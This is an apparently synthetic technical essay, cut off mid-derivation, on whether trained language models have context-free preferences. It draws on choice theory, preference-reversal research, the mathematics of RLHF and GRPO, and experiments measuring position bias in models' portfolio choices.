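# Framing, order and menu effects as evidence about whether trained models have context-free preferences

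## What would a context-free preference be?

Language models will answer almost any question about which of two options they would choose, but their answers often depend on how the options are presented. Suppose a user asks a model whether it would rather sort medical records or translate court letters, and it picks the records, which are listed first. The user then swaps the order, changes nothing else, and the model picks the letters. The jobs are the same in both prompts, so a strict ranking of the jobs alone cannot explain both answers.

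The model may have no ranking of X and Y, but the same answers could come from a model that does rank them and also favours whichever comes first, or from one that values them so nearly equally that chance decides. Economists and psychologists have argued over the human version of this problem for more than half a century, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### Options, menus and frames

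A policy is a trained system's rule for turning an input into probabilities over outputs or actions. A language model's input is the prompt, and its outputs are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. An option is one of the things to choose from, which here means the job itself rather than the line describing it or the letter beside it. A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. A frame is any feature of the presentation that can vary without changing the options, such as their order, labels or wording.

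That last condition is more problematic than it looks. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, an economics paper on choice under framing, warn that some apparent frames are information a rational chooser ought to use. In their example, a matchmaker picks a man for a particular woman, and the choice should depend on who the woman is. Prompts may raise a similar problem. If users tend to put the better option first, then order is weak evidence about which job is better, and it is not obviously a mistake for a policy to respond to it.

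A preference relation specifies which options an agent ranks at least as high as which others. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. A relation with both properties is a complete ordering, and one can write it as a single list from best to worst, possibly with ties.

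Indifference is easy to confuse with a preferential gap. An agent is indifferent between two options when it values them exactly equally, so any small improvement to one settles the choice. In a preferential gap, the agent also prefers neither option, but a small improvement need not settle the choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. An extra ten dollars a month in the second country, usually called a sweetening, would hardly decide the matter, though it would if the two lives were exactly tied. An agent with a complete ordering can be indifferent between options but can't have preferential gaps.

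Completeness matters because some theorems about agents that resist shutdown assume it, and those theorems would not apply to a policy with preferential gaps. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists menu-independence among the premises of a theorem in the same literature, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Menu-independence requires that a preference between two options hold in every menu containing both.

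Most experiments on language models use forced choice, where the model must answer with one of the listed options. This cannot directly reveal a gap in the policy's preferences, because the policy has to name something. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a completeness index, but the name can mislead. The index measures the probability that the answer is one of the listed options, "A" or "B", rather than some other token, so a policy with gaps everywhere could score perfectly.

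### When choices fit one ranking

Salant and Rubinstein write c(A, f) for the option that an agent picks from menu A in frame f. In the job example, A is {X, Y} both times, but c(A, f) changes when f changes from "X first" to "Y first". Choice is context-free when c(A, f) is the same for every f and the choices from different menus all fit one ranking.

The standard test of the second condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest form, it requires that an agent that picks x from a menu containing y never picks y from a menu containing x. With a third job Z, proofreading manuals, the policy would violate the axiom if it picked X from {X, Y, Z} but Y from {X, Y}. No ranking yields both choices, because the first puts X above Y and the second puts Y above X.

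The axiom also rules out cycles. Suppose the policy picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No two of these choices conflict, but any choice from all three jobs will conflict with one of them. If the policy picks X, it passes over Z, which it picked when the choice was between X and Z. Picking Y conflicts with its choice of X over Y, and picking Z conflicts with its choice of Y over Z. An agent that satisfies the axiom on every pair and every triple therefore has transitive choices.

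A context-free preference is a ranking of options that stays the same across frames and menus. If a model's choices fit a single ranking however the frame and menu change, that is strong evidence of such a preference, but it does not quite prove that the underlying values are complete. An agent whose values don't rank some options against each other would also choose consistently if a fixed habit always filled those gaps in the same, mutually consistent way.

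Language models rarely put all their probability on one answer, and c(A, f) has to give way to a probability of choosing each option. The usual bridge is the random utility model, in which each option has a value plus a random disturbance and the agent chooses the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a particular skewed distribution, the Gumbel, then for two jobs

P(X) = exp(u(X)/τ) / [exp(u(X)/τ) + exp(u(Y)/τ)]

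where u(X) and u(Y) are the values and τ is the size of the disturbance. The log-odds of X against Y, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, are then simply (u(X) − u(Y))/τ. Zero is an even split.

Buchanan and Foster prove that next-token sampling in a language model has exactly this form. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature corresponds to τ. An economist has to infer u from people's choices, but anyone can read the scores directly from a model with public weights.

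The model's scores belong to tokens such as "A" and "B", and the model computes them afresh for each prompt. Any set of scores within a single prompt is a ranking, so transitivity there is automatic, as Buchanan and Foster note. Even a policy that assigned no job a consistent value across prompts would have an exact random utility representation within each prompt. Whether one set of values underlies the choices in many prompts is an empirical question. If it does, the choice probabilities across those prompts must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, regularity and stochastic transitivity.

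### Five explanations of a reversal

At least five different accounts of the policy would produce the two answers about jobs.

The simplest explanation for a reversal is a single preference ordering with random noise in the answers. Suppose the log-odds favour X by 0.4 in either order. The policy then picks X about 60 percent of the time, and two independent answers disagree about 48 percent of the time, so one reversal is barely evidence of an order effect. If noise is the only cause, the share of X answers over many repetitions will be the same in both orders. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise. If the policy still reverses, we need either another explanation or a broader notion of noise, in which each change to a prompt shifts the scores by an amount that looks random across prompts.

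A second account keeps the single ordering and adds a systematic presentation bias, which Buchanan and Foster allow for in their estimates as a constant added to the first option's score. If the constant is 1.0, the value gap is 0.4 in favour of X, and the temperature is 1, the log-odds for X are 1.4 when X comes first and −0.6 when it comes second. The policy therefore picks X 80 percent of the time in one order and 35 percent in the other. Its majority choice reliably reverses with the order, even though it values job X more. The bias flips the majority choice only when it is larger than the value gap, so a policy could reverse on close calls and stay consistent on everything else.

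Or the policy may have several orderings, with the context selecting among them. Salant and Rubinstein call this a Salient Consideration function. Each frame triggers an ordering, and the agent picks the option that ranks highest in it. For example, a question about careers might make pay the main consideration, while one about public service might favor usefulness. Choices within either frame would still obey the weak axiom.

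The policy could also have only a partial ordering. It would rank some pairs of jobs the same way in every frame but have no preference between others, including X and Y. When forced to choose between those, its answer would depend on some feature of the presentation, such as position.

The last possibility is that the policy has no ordering and builds each choice from the cues in the prompt. Its choices could still show regularities, because similar prompts contain similar cues, but no ranking of jobs would exist before or after the question.

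One can settle by definition whether a preference must be context-free. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it remains stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. Under this definition, a reliable framing effect is enough to show that preferences are incomplete. They concede that a complete model could allow for occasional random changes, and base their argument on changes that depend systematically on how the options are presented. But a policy that gives each job a stable value and has a fixed bias towards whichever is listed first would also make choices that change systematically with the order. The definition is reasonable for designing recommender systems, one of their concerns, but it does not help to find out what training produced.

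Choice data have trouble separating these accounts even without such definitions. Take job X, the same job at slightly lower pay (call it X−), and job Y. Suppose an observer records which options the policy ever picks from each menu, without noting the frame:

| Menu | Picked in at least one frame |
|---|---|
| X, X− | X |
| X, Y | X and Y |
| X−, Y | X− and Y |
| X, X−, Y | X and Y |

This record could come from a partial ordering that ranks X above X− and leaves Y unranked against both. It could also come from two complete orderings, X, X−, Y and Y, X, X−, with the frame determining which applies. Salant and Rubinstein prove that every transitive partial ordering has a matching set of complete orderings, one for each frame. The converse holds under the mild condition that if the agent sometimes picks an option from each of two menus, it also sometimes picks that option from the two combined.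 The record does rule out exact indifference, because if X and X− were both tied with Y, they would be tied with each other.

Some policies with several orderings make choices that no partial ordering could produce. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, an agent picks the best option when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad one. It never picks the middle option from all three, but it sometimes picks that option from a pair.

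Noting the frame helps only somewhat in telling a gap in a model's preferences from a set of context-dependent orderings, because a gap that each frame fills consistently is also a set of orderings, one per frame. The way the frame fills the gap is probably a better clue. Saying that the model has several orderings seems apt if the context changes how much weight it gives pay against usefulness, but strained if position alone decides between X and Y.

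An agent's choice procedure can also make options look tied when they aren't. Salant and Rubinstein describe an agent that reads down a list and takes the first option above some threshold, or the last option if none qualifies. If we ignore list order, all the options above the threshold look tied, though the agent may value some far more than others. A reordering experiment would find a large position effect in this agent even though it does have values.

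### Constructed or discovered?

The idea that a choice may reflect no underlying preference ordering comes from research on people. Slovic's 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire.

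Much of that evidence concerns gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. When choosing between them, people split about evenly. When naming the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time, and 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet did the same. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later tried to discredit such findings with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible criticisms and artefacts, but people still reversed their preferences.

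Slovic concludes that people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a master list, for instance by starting from a prominent number and adjusting, or by going with the most important attribute. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title as Slovic's paper, add that people may use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. Simon et al. (2008) go further and suggest that a preference constructed for one decision does not constrain the next.

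"Constructed" can also mean only that preferences vary with context, as *Values and preferences*, a review of the term, observes. In this weaker sense, all five explanations allow for some construction. The claim that competes with the other four is the stronger one, that no ranking exists until the question arrives.

One finding in Slovic's own review counts against such a strong reading of the casino result. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman extended the design by having people also choose between each bet and a sum of cash, so that a cycle in their choices would show up. Only 10 percent of the reversals involved a cycle. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, mostly because people named too high a price for the long shot. That looks more like a bias in one way of asking, or like having two preference orderings, than like having no ordering at all. The experimenters cautioned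 that choices don't necessarily show the true preference and prices a distorted one.

Plott took the opposing view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes Plott's discovered preference hypothesis as the view that each person has coherent preferences, which unfamiliar tasks fail to reveal, and that people learn to choose according to them with enough incentive and experience. Anomalies would then be errors in stating a preference. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) examines this interpretation for survey methods.

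The experimental results are mixed. Slovic reports two studies that finally eliminated preference reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and his co-workers found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted through repeated, paid experience. Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's method, arguing that Plott assumes rationality is latent whenever behaviour fails to show it, and uses psychology only to explain the failures.

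Kahneman later proposed to Sugden something close to a test, which was to put both frames to the same person. People who have lost a theatre ticket often decline to buy another, while people who have lost the same amount in cash still buy one. Kahneman had no controlled data, but he had informally observed that people who answered the ticket question first often revised their answer after the cash question, whereas those who answered in the other order kept theirs. They seemed to treat one answer as more their own. Another well-known pair of problems describes the same epidemic programme by lives saved or by lives lost. Kahneman's impression was that people who saw their two answers to these problems side by side could not choose between them, and he commented, "So completeness fails." Sugden points out that the test also requires people's judgements about which frame is right to be stable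 across contexts.

Plott's hypothesis predicts that experience will make choices consistent. This is awkward to apply to language models because their nearest equivalent to experience is further training, which can create a ranking as well as reveal one. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards risk attitudes they had chosen in advance, and its choices then closely matched those targets. So even if a model's reversals disappear after more training, it may have had no ranking before.

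## Does training on a scalar reward make choices independent of presentation?

Further training can create a ranking of the options, but training on a scalar reward doesn't always do so. The reward scores an answer to a prompt, and the prompt contains the presentation as well as the options. A policy that learns to earn high rewards should choose by the order of those rewards, but that order may depend on how the options are presented.

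### What a reward ranks

Researchers write the reward as r(x, y), the number assigned to response y for prompt x. Order, wording and menu are all part of x. Suppose prompt x₁ offers the two jobs from before, X (sorting medical records) as option A and Y (translating court letters) as option B, and prompt x₂ swaps them. The reward ranks the answers to each prompt separately. To express one ranking of the jobs, a reward that puts A above B in x₁ would have to put B above A in x₂, but the definition of a reward doesn't require this. A function that gives 1 for "A" and 0 for "B" on both prompts is a valid scalar reward, and the policy that maximises it picks whichever job is listed first.

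A scalar reward also allows choices to depend on the menu. Suppose the third job, Z (proofreading manuals), is available again, and a grader gives 1 for choosing X over Y, Y over Z, or Z over X, and 0 for the opposite choices, whatever the order or wording. The policy that maximizes this reward chooses the same job from each pair however the two are ordered, but no ranking of the three jobs fits its choices.

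These graders are perverse. A designer could instead give each job a fixed value and reward the policy with the value of the job it names. That reward contains a context-free ranking, but the policy might not learn it.

The form of the policy's output can't show whether training on a scalar reward makes choices independent of presentation. Buchanan and Foster prove that a random utility representation exists for a single prompt, but one exists even for a network with random weights, because the logarithm of each answer's probability can always serve as its "value".

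Buchanan and Foster then make their substantive assumption, that the score of answer i in prompt x is κV_i(x) + ζ(x). Here V is the answer's value, κ is a scale that they assume is the same in every prompt, and ζ is a shift that all the answers in a prompt share, so it cancels when those answers are compared. V still depends on x, whereas a context-free preference would mean that V depends only on which job the answer names.

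### What the starting model contributes

Reward training of a language model usually begins with a model that can already answer questions. Pretraining has taught it to predict text, and instruction tuning has taught it to imitate example answers to requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then tune the policy to earn high reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. In the notation used here, the objective that Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give for this method is, for each prompt, to maximise

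E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and E is the average over responses drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define a candidate

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

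where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π\*/π₀) + β ln Z(x). Put this into the objective and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), so it can only bring the divergence down to zero, which it does by equalling π\*. The new probability of each response is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(r/β).

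For two answers, it is easier to see what this means in log-odds:

ln[π\*(A)/π\*(B)] = ln[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]/β

Training adds the reward gap to whatever log-odds the model started with. Suppose the starting model knows nothing about the jobs but favours the label A by odds of 4 to 1, and suppose the reward depends only on the job and favours X. The probability of choosing X after training is then:

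| Reward gap for X, divided by β | X is option A | X is option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training signal) | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 92% | 40% |
| 3 | 99% | 83% |

With a gap of 1, the policy picks X 92 percent of the time when X is option A but 40 percent of the time when X is option B. With a gap of 3, it usually picks X in both orders. Order stops changing the majority choice once the gap passes ln 4, about 1.39.

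The reward in this example is fully context-free and the training is flawless, yet the choice still reverses when the gap is 1. The policy has nevertheless learned a ranking. If we average the log-odds for X over the two orders, the label bias cancels and we get exactly 1, the reward gap. This is the second of the five explanations, one ordering plus a presentation bias, and here the bias comes from the starting model. It cancels exactly because it is purely a label bias. If the starting model's odds shifted erratically with every change of wording, the trained policy would keep those shifts, and its reversals would look like noise.

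### Where the biases come from

To distinguish the context dependence a model brings to reward training from what later training adds, it helps to compare models before and after tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this for three human biases, including the certainty effect, a pull towards a sure prize even when a gamble has the higher expected value. Each bias score was the share of choices for a target option in prompts designed to trigger the bias, minus the share in control prompts. On the certainty effect, the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a version also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral, an open model, went from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. Results for the decoy effect, another of the three biases, were more mixed.

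They concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases. But they read the pretrained models' choices from the likelihood of each candidate answer and the tuned models' choices mostly from generated text, so some of the difference may come from using different methods.

In a follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the causes by swapping instruction data between two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination, then scored every resulting model on 32 biases. The models grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, the two groupings scored 0.104 and 0.028. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the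 same pattern.

A score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlap heavily, and the controlled experiment had only two base models. They differ in architecture, so "pretraining" covers everything that distinguishes T5 from OLMo. Even so, the swap corrects the impression the 2023 results gave. Tuning raised T5's certainty effect from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowered OLMo's from 0.00 to −0.13. It seems that tuning can change the size of a bias considerably, while the pretrained model has more influence on the overall pattern. Neither instruction dataset involved rewards, though, so the experiment is evidence about π₀ in the formula, not about how reward training changes it.

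Pretraining text is full of people making biased choices, so copying is an obvious possible cause of biases in models' choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. In one condition, they also told the models that people prefer 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, along with similar choices. This isn't evidence about which currency people like, since 28 is more than 26. Both models still became more willing to take a sure payment over a lottery when the payment was in the currency people had "chosen".

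In another experiment, the models read that people in a study had been either averse to losses or drawn to gambles, and they shifted their own choices to match. Whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43 made no detectable difference. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract of a meta-analysis that put the figure for people at 1.96, and 1.04 times as heavily after reading an abstract that put it at 1.07.

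This is indirect evidence about origins, because Yechiam and Tarabeih changed the prompts and not the training data. The experiment with abstracts also instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying was just following instructions. But the currency experiments show that reported human behaviour can act on a model's choices as one more feature of x. The choices also responded to the size of the payoff, which limited the copying. When people really did prefer one currency and following them did not reduce the expected value, 37.5 percent of the simulated agents took the sure payment only in that currency. When following them meant giving up half the expected value, 17 percent did.

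### Learning from comparisons within one prompt

In the formula for π\*, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it. At the optimum, only the differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, removes more. It samples several responses to one prompt and replaces each reward r_i with an "advantage",

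A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and the advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. Suppose one prompt draws two responses worth 10 and 8, and another draws two worth 4 and 2. The advantages are +1 and −1 both times. Training pushes the response worth 8 down and the response worth 4 up, which is right within each prompt, but it supplies no information that 8 is better than 4. In groups of two, as Vojnovic and Yun show, only the sign of the difference survives.

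This does not by itself cause order effects. If the reward ranks X above Y in both orders, GRPO pushes towards X in both. But it does not make choices from separate menus consistent with each other, and it would train the circular choices among X, Y and Z as readily as consistent ones.

Some rewards are relative even before this standardisation. One version of the method in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a response by comparing it with each of the others sampled for the same prompt and averaging the results. The same response can therefore earn a different reward if the other samples change. Other methods add a bonus for differing from the other samples, to keep a model's answers varied.

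Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group average changes the goal of training when a response's reward depends on the others in its group. Training can then favour a response because it lowers the others' rewards. With K responses per group, a bonus for pairwise difference enters the expected update at only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, which is zero for groups of two, a third for groups of four and three sevenths for groups of eight. They tested this on a nine-billion-parameter model that picked one of four lettered options of decreasing quality. With groups of two, the model put all its probability on the best option, however large the bonus was.

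In the simplest of these cases, the trained policy's probabilities still follow the order of quality, and group size affects only how unevenly the policy spreads them. The probabilities are then a poor guide to how much better the reward function rates one option than another. A reward that multiplies a response's quality by its distance from the others is harder to reconcile with the idea that training instils a utility function. Gao and colleagues show that, with this reward and groups larger than two, GRPO's expected update is not the gradient of any objective, so training does not optimise any single quantity even though each response receives a scalar score.

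### When the annotators' menu distorts the reward

A related problem is that RLHF's reward models build in independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. Developers usually fit them with a logit model, in which the probability that a person picks response y from a set is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the set. The ratio of any two responses' probabilities therefore depends only on their own rewards.

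*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's choices between texts can't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any text has near-equivalents. In the paper's example, a model guesses someone's favourite pet, and half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly. If "feline" is added, a logit model with equal rewards predicts that the share choosing "dog" falls to a third. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and only cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

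This kind of splitting can reverse a reward model's ranking. Xu and colleagues collected terse answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate human annotators. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. With one answer of each kind per query, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per query, its accuracy fell below 50 percent. The three GPT-4 answers split their 70 percent, so each was chosen about 23 percent of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer was chosen about 30 percent of the time. A logit model can fit those shares only by giving the GPT-3.5 answer a higher reward.

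The damage is small when annotators compare two responses at a time, as they ordinarily do. IIA applies to the sets of responses that annotators compare, whereas a menu of jobs is part of the prompt. When a model chooses from {X, Y} and then from {X, Y, Z}, it is answering two different prompts, and the logit form doesn't constrain how the rewards for one relate to the rewards for the other. So a policy trained with a reward model that satisfies IIA can still change its relative odds of choosing X and Y when Z is added to the menu.

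### Values learned relative to their context

People also seem to subtract a context's average and adjust for its range when they learn from rewards. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found that this helps people learn but leads to irrational preferences when options move to a new menu. Experimenters usually let people learn the payoffs of slot machines in fixed pairs and then test them on new pairings.

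*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports one such experiment, in which some pairs of machines paid 1 or 0 and others paid 0 or −1. The key comparison was between the better machine from a losing pair, which paid −0.1 or −0.2 on average, and the worse machine from a winning pair, which paid +0.1 or +0.2. People chose the machine with the higher average payoff only 40 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent correct choices across the whole test. Many seem to have remembered which machine was better in its pair rather than how much it paid.

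*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* offers a rival explanation. It reanalyses six earlier datasets, two of them from Bavard and colleagues, and attributes such choices at least partly to repetition. People repeatedly pick the better machine in a pair and may keep picking it from habit. If so, they could have learned the payoffs correctly and still have chosen badly. Here again, it is hard to tell a missing or distorted ranking from a sound one combined with a bias.

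Language models behave in a similar way when they learn from results listed in a prompt. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) first reported the effect. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri extended it to five slot-machine tasks and four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). They assigned letters to the machines at random and shuffled the machines' order in each prompt, so a preference for one letter or position can't explain the results. In one version of the prompt, they spelled out how the payoffs in each round compared.

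Those comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent but lowered it on new pairings from 77 to 73 percent. In one task, the machine that had usually won its old pair was the ideal choice in half of the new pairings. The models chose it 58 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 72 percent with the comparisons. Their choices fitted a learner that values each payoff partly on an absolute scale and partly relative to the other payoffs in the same round. The models still did well above chance on new pairings, so they had not lost the absolute values altogether.

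The weights of these models did not change during the task, so the experiments are not direct evidence about reward training, but they do make one worry about GRPO more concrete. In the earlier example, a response worth 8 lost to one worth 10, while a response worth 4 beat one worth 2. If a network generalised by treating options that lost as bad and options that won as good, it might prefer the option worth 4 to the one worth 8 when a new menu offered both. This is a conjecture, and a network that had learned to recognise what makes an option valuable would choose the one worth 8.

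### When training does favour invariance

Reward training can still favour choices that don't depend on presentation. Suppose a developer shows every menu in both orders and in many wordings, and gives the policy a reward of 1 for picking job X and 0 for picking job Y. A policy that always answers "A" earns 0.5 on average, while one that picks X in either position earns 1, so the reward favours a rule that ignores position. Since the same network handles all the prompts, learning to recognise X in one of them should also help in the others. Such training could produce a good deal of invariance even if nobody was aiming for a context-free preference.

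The penalty for leaving the starting model may not be much of an obstacle either. Vojnovic and Yun note that the default β in TRL, a widely used training library, was 0.04. At that value, a reward gap of about 0.06 is enough in the formula for π\* to overcome starting odds of 4 to 1. That figure does not carry over to GRPO, which applies its penalty differently, but Vojnovic and Yun suggest that at such settings its results may also mostly reflect the reward. Standardising rewards within a prompt helps when they are close, because in a group of two a tiny but reliable difference gives the same push as a large one. On this view, we would expect the reversal in the worked example from weak or unfinished training, and a well-trained policy should show it only rarely.

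That argument is strong when its conditions hold, but they are demanding. The reward must not depend on presentation, yet a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge may have a position bias. The policy also has to sample both answers. If it initially favors one answer by 4 to 1, a group of two samples contains both answers 32 percent of the time, but at 99 to 1 only 2 percent of the time. When both samples give the same answer, they earn the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal from them. A strong bias can therefore prevent the comparisons that would correct it. The argument also covers only the features that the developer varied, and a policy that is consistent across orders could still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

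Shuffling also doesn't remove bias when two options earn the same reward. There is then no reward gap to add to the starting log-odds, so the model keeps whatever bias it began with. The same is true if no training prompt compared the options and nothing the policy learned elsewhere affects the choice. Many choices in preference experiments are probably like this, since few developers have a reason to reward a model for preferring medical records to court letters.

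## What happens when the options change places?

If training gave a model no reason to drop a bias toward options in a certain position, that bias should show most clearly when the options differ little in other ways. This can be tested by asking every question twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

Researchers first studied reordering with multiple-choice exam questions. According to *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) and Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the order of the answers changes how well language models score. These questions have right answers, so a model that switches its answer when the order changes has made a mistake, whatever it prefers. Later experiments tested choices with no right answer and agents that buy things. The effect of order in these experiments ranges from almost nothing to nearly total,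 depending on the model and the task.

### Portfolios in two orders

Buchanan and Foster ran the most useful of these experiments for our question. They asked twelve models, none of them reasoning models, to choose between two investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return (2 to 18 percent) and standard deviation (a measure of risk, 10 to 55 percent) of options A and B. It ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token was the choice. Every menu was also presented with the portfolios swapped. For seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, which leaves no sampling noise. For the other five, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking the same question 20 times or more.

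One test offered each of 170 portfolios against an exact copy of itself. A policy with no position bias, meaning no tendency to pick an option because of its place or label, would split its probability evenly. Buchanan and Foster measure this with a reflexivity index,

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one label gets everything. The average ranged from 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, about what a 58–42 split would give, to 0.000 for Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A score of zero here does no harm in itself. The investor ends up with the same portfolio either way, and always taking the first of two identical things may just be how a policy deals with indifference.

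Pairs of different options are more informative. Buchanan and Foster counted how often each of the seven open models favoured the same slot in both orders, which means that position rather than content determined the choice. They tested each model on three kinds of menu, with 180 pairs of each kind.

| The two portfolios | Choices fixed by position | Range across models | Average pull of the content, in log-odds |
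|---|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% | 4–20% | 4.2 |
| Equal estimated utility | 42% | 27–59% | 1.8 |

The utility in the last row comes from the formula μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. This formula only approximates what the models do. Log-odds of 1.8 are odds of about 6 to 1, so many of the "equal" pairs were not ties by the models' own scores.

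In their main text, Buchanan and Foster write that the models show position bias only when the two portfolios are identical, so the bias has no economic consequence. But the appendix they cite for details contains the table with the 14 and 42 percent figures. In real trade-offs between return and risk, the order of the options changed which portfolio the investor got in one choice out of seven. The appendix's commentary acknowledges this and is more reliable than the main text. However, it covers only the open models, so we don't know how often order changes the choice in real trade-offs for the other five.

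A model can seem to choose by position even when it has no systematic bias. If the noise differs from prompt to prompt, a model that is indifferent between two portfolios will favour the same slot in both orders in half of the pairs by luck. Luck alone would not make the errors lean one way, but they do. On a separate set of trade-offs, the average bonus for option A was between 0.17 and 1.38 log-odds in six of the open models and −0.57 in Gemma 4, all clearly different from zero. Labels and positions moved together in these menus, but Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, so the letter "A" is probably not the main cause.

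When Buchanan and Foster told four of the small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in three and changed direction in the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios, so some of the increase reflects more decisive answers overall. But relative to the models' response to returns, the bias still roughly tripled in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, and grew by about two thirds in Ministral 3.

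### How to subtract a position bonus

If the bias is a fixed bonus for the first option, we can remove it. Let d be the value gap between X and Y in log-odds, and b the bonus for coming first. When X is option A, the log-odds of A against B are d + b. After the swap, Y is option A, and the log-odds of A against B are −d + b. Half the difference is

½[(d + b) − (−d + b)] = d

and half the sum is b. In the earlier example with a value gap of 0.4 and a bonus of 1.0, the two log-odds are 1.4 and 0.6, and half their difference is 0.4 again. Buchanan and Foster apply this correction to every pair before they test for consistency. The last column of the table uses it too.

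They describe the correction as requiring a constant bonus, but the algebra also works if the bonus varies from menu to menu, as long as it is the same in both orders of each menu.

This leeway matters because the bonus changes from one set of menus to another. Qwen 3 8B averaged a bonus of +0.30 on menus that Buchanan and Foster had picked for statistical efficiency, and about −0.99 on menus drawn at random from the same grid. So it leaned towards the first option on the efficient menus and towards the second on the random ones. When Buchanan and Foster sorted the random menus into three groups by difficulty, the average bonus differed by about 0.9 log-odds between the highest and lowest groups for Gemma 2, but by only 0.07 for Llama 3.1 70B.

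The bonus can be much larger when the two portfolios are identical. Qwen 3 14B's reflexivity index was 0.0009, which implies average log-odds of more than 7 for one of the two labels, compared with an average bonus of 1.38 on trade-offs. The model is therefore not just adding a constant amount to the first option's score.

The correction fails when the bonus depends on which option comes first. A very high return, for instance, might count for more in the first line of a menu than in the second. Write b_X for the bonus when X is first and b_Y for the bonus when Y is first. Half the difference is now

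d + (b_X − b_Y)/2

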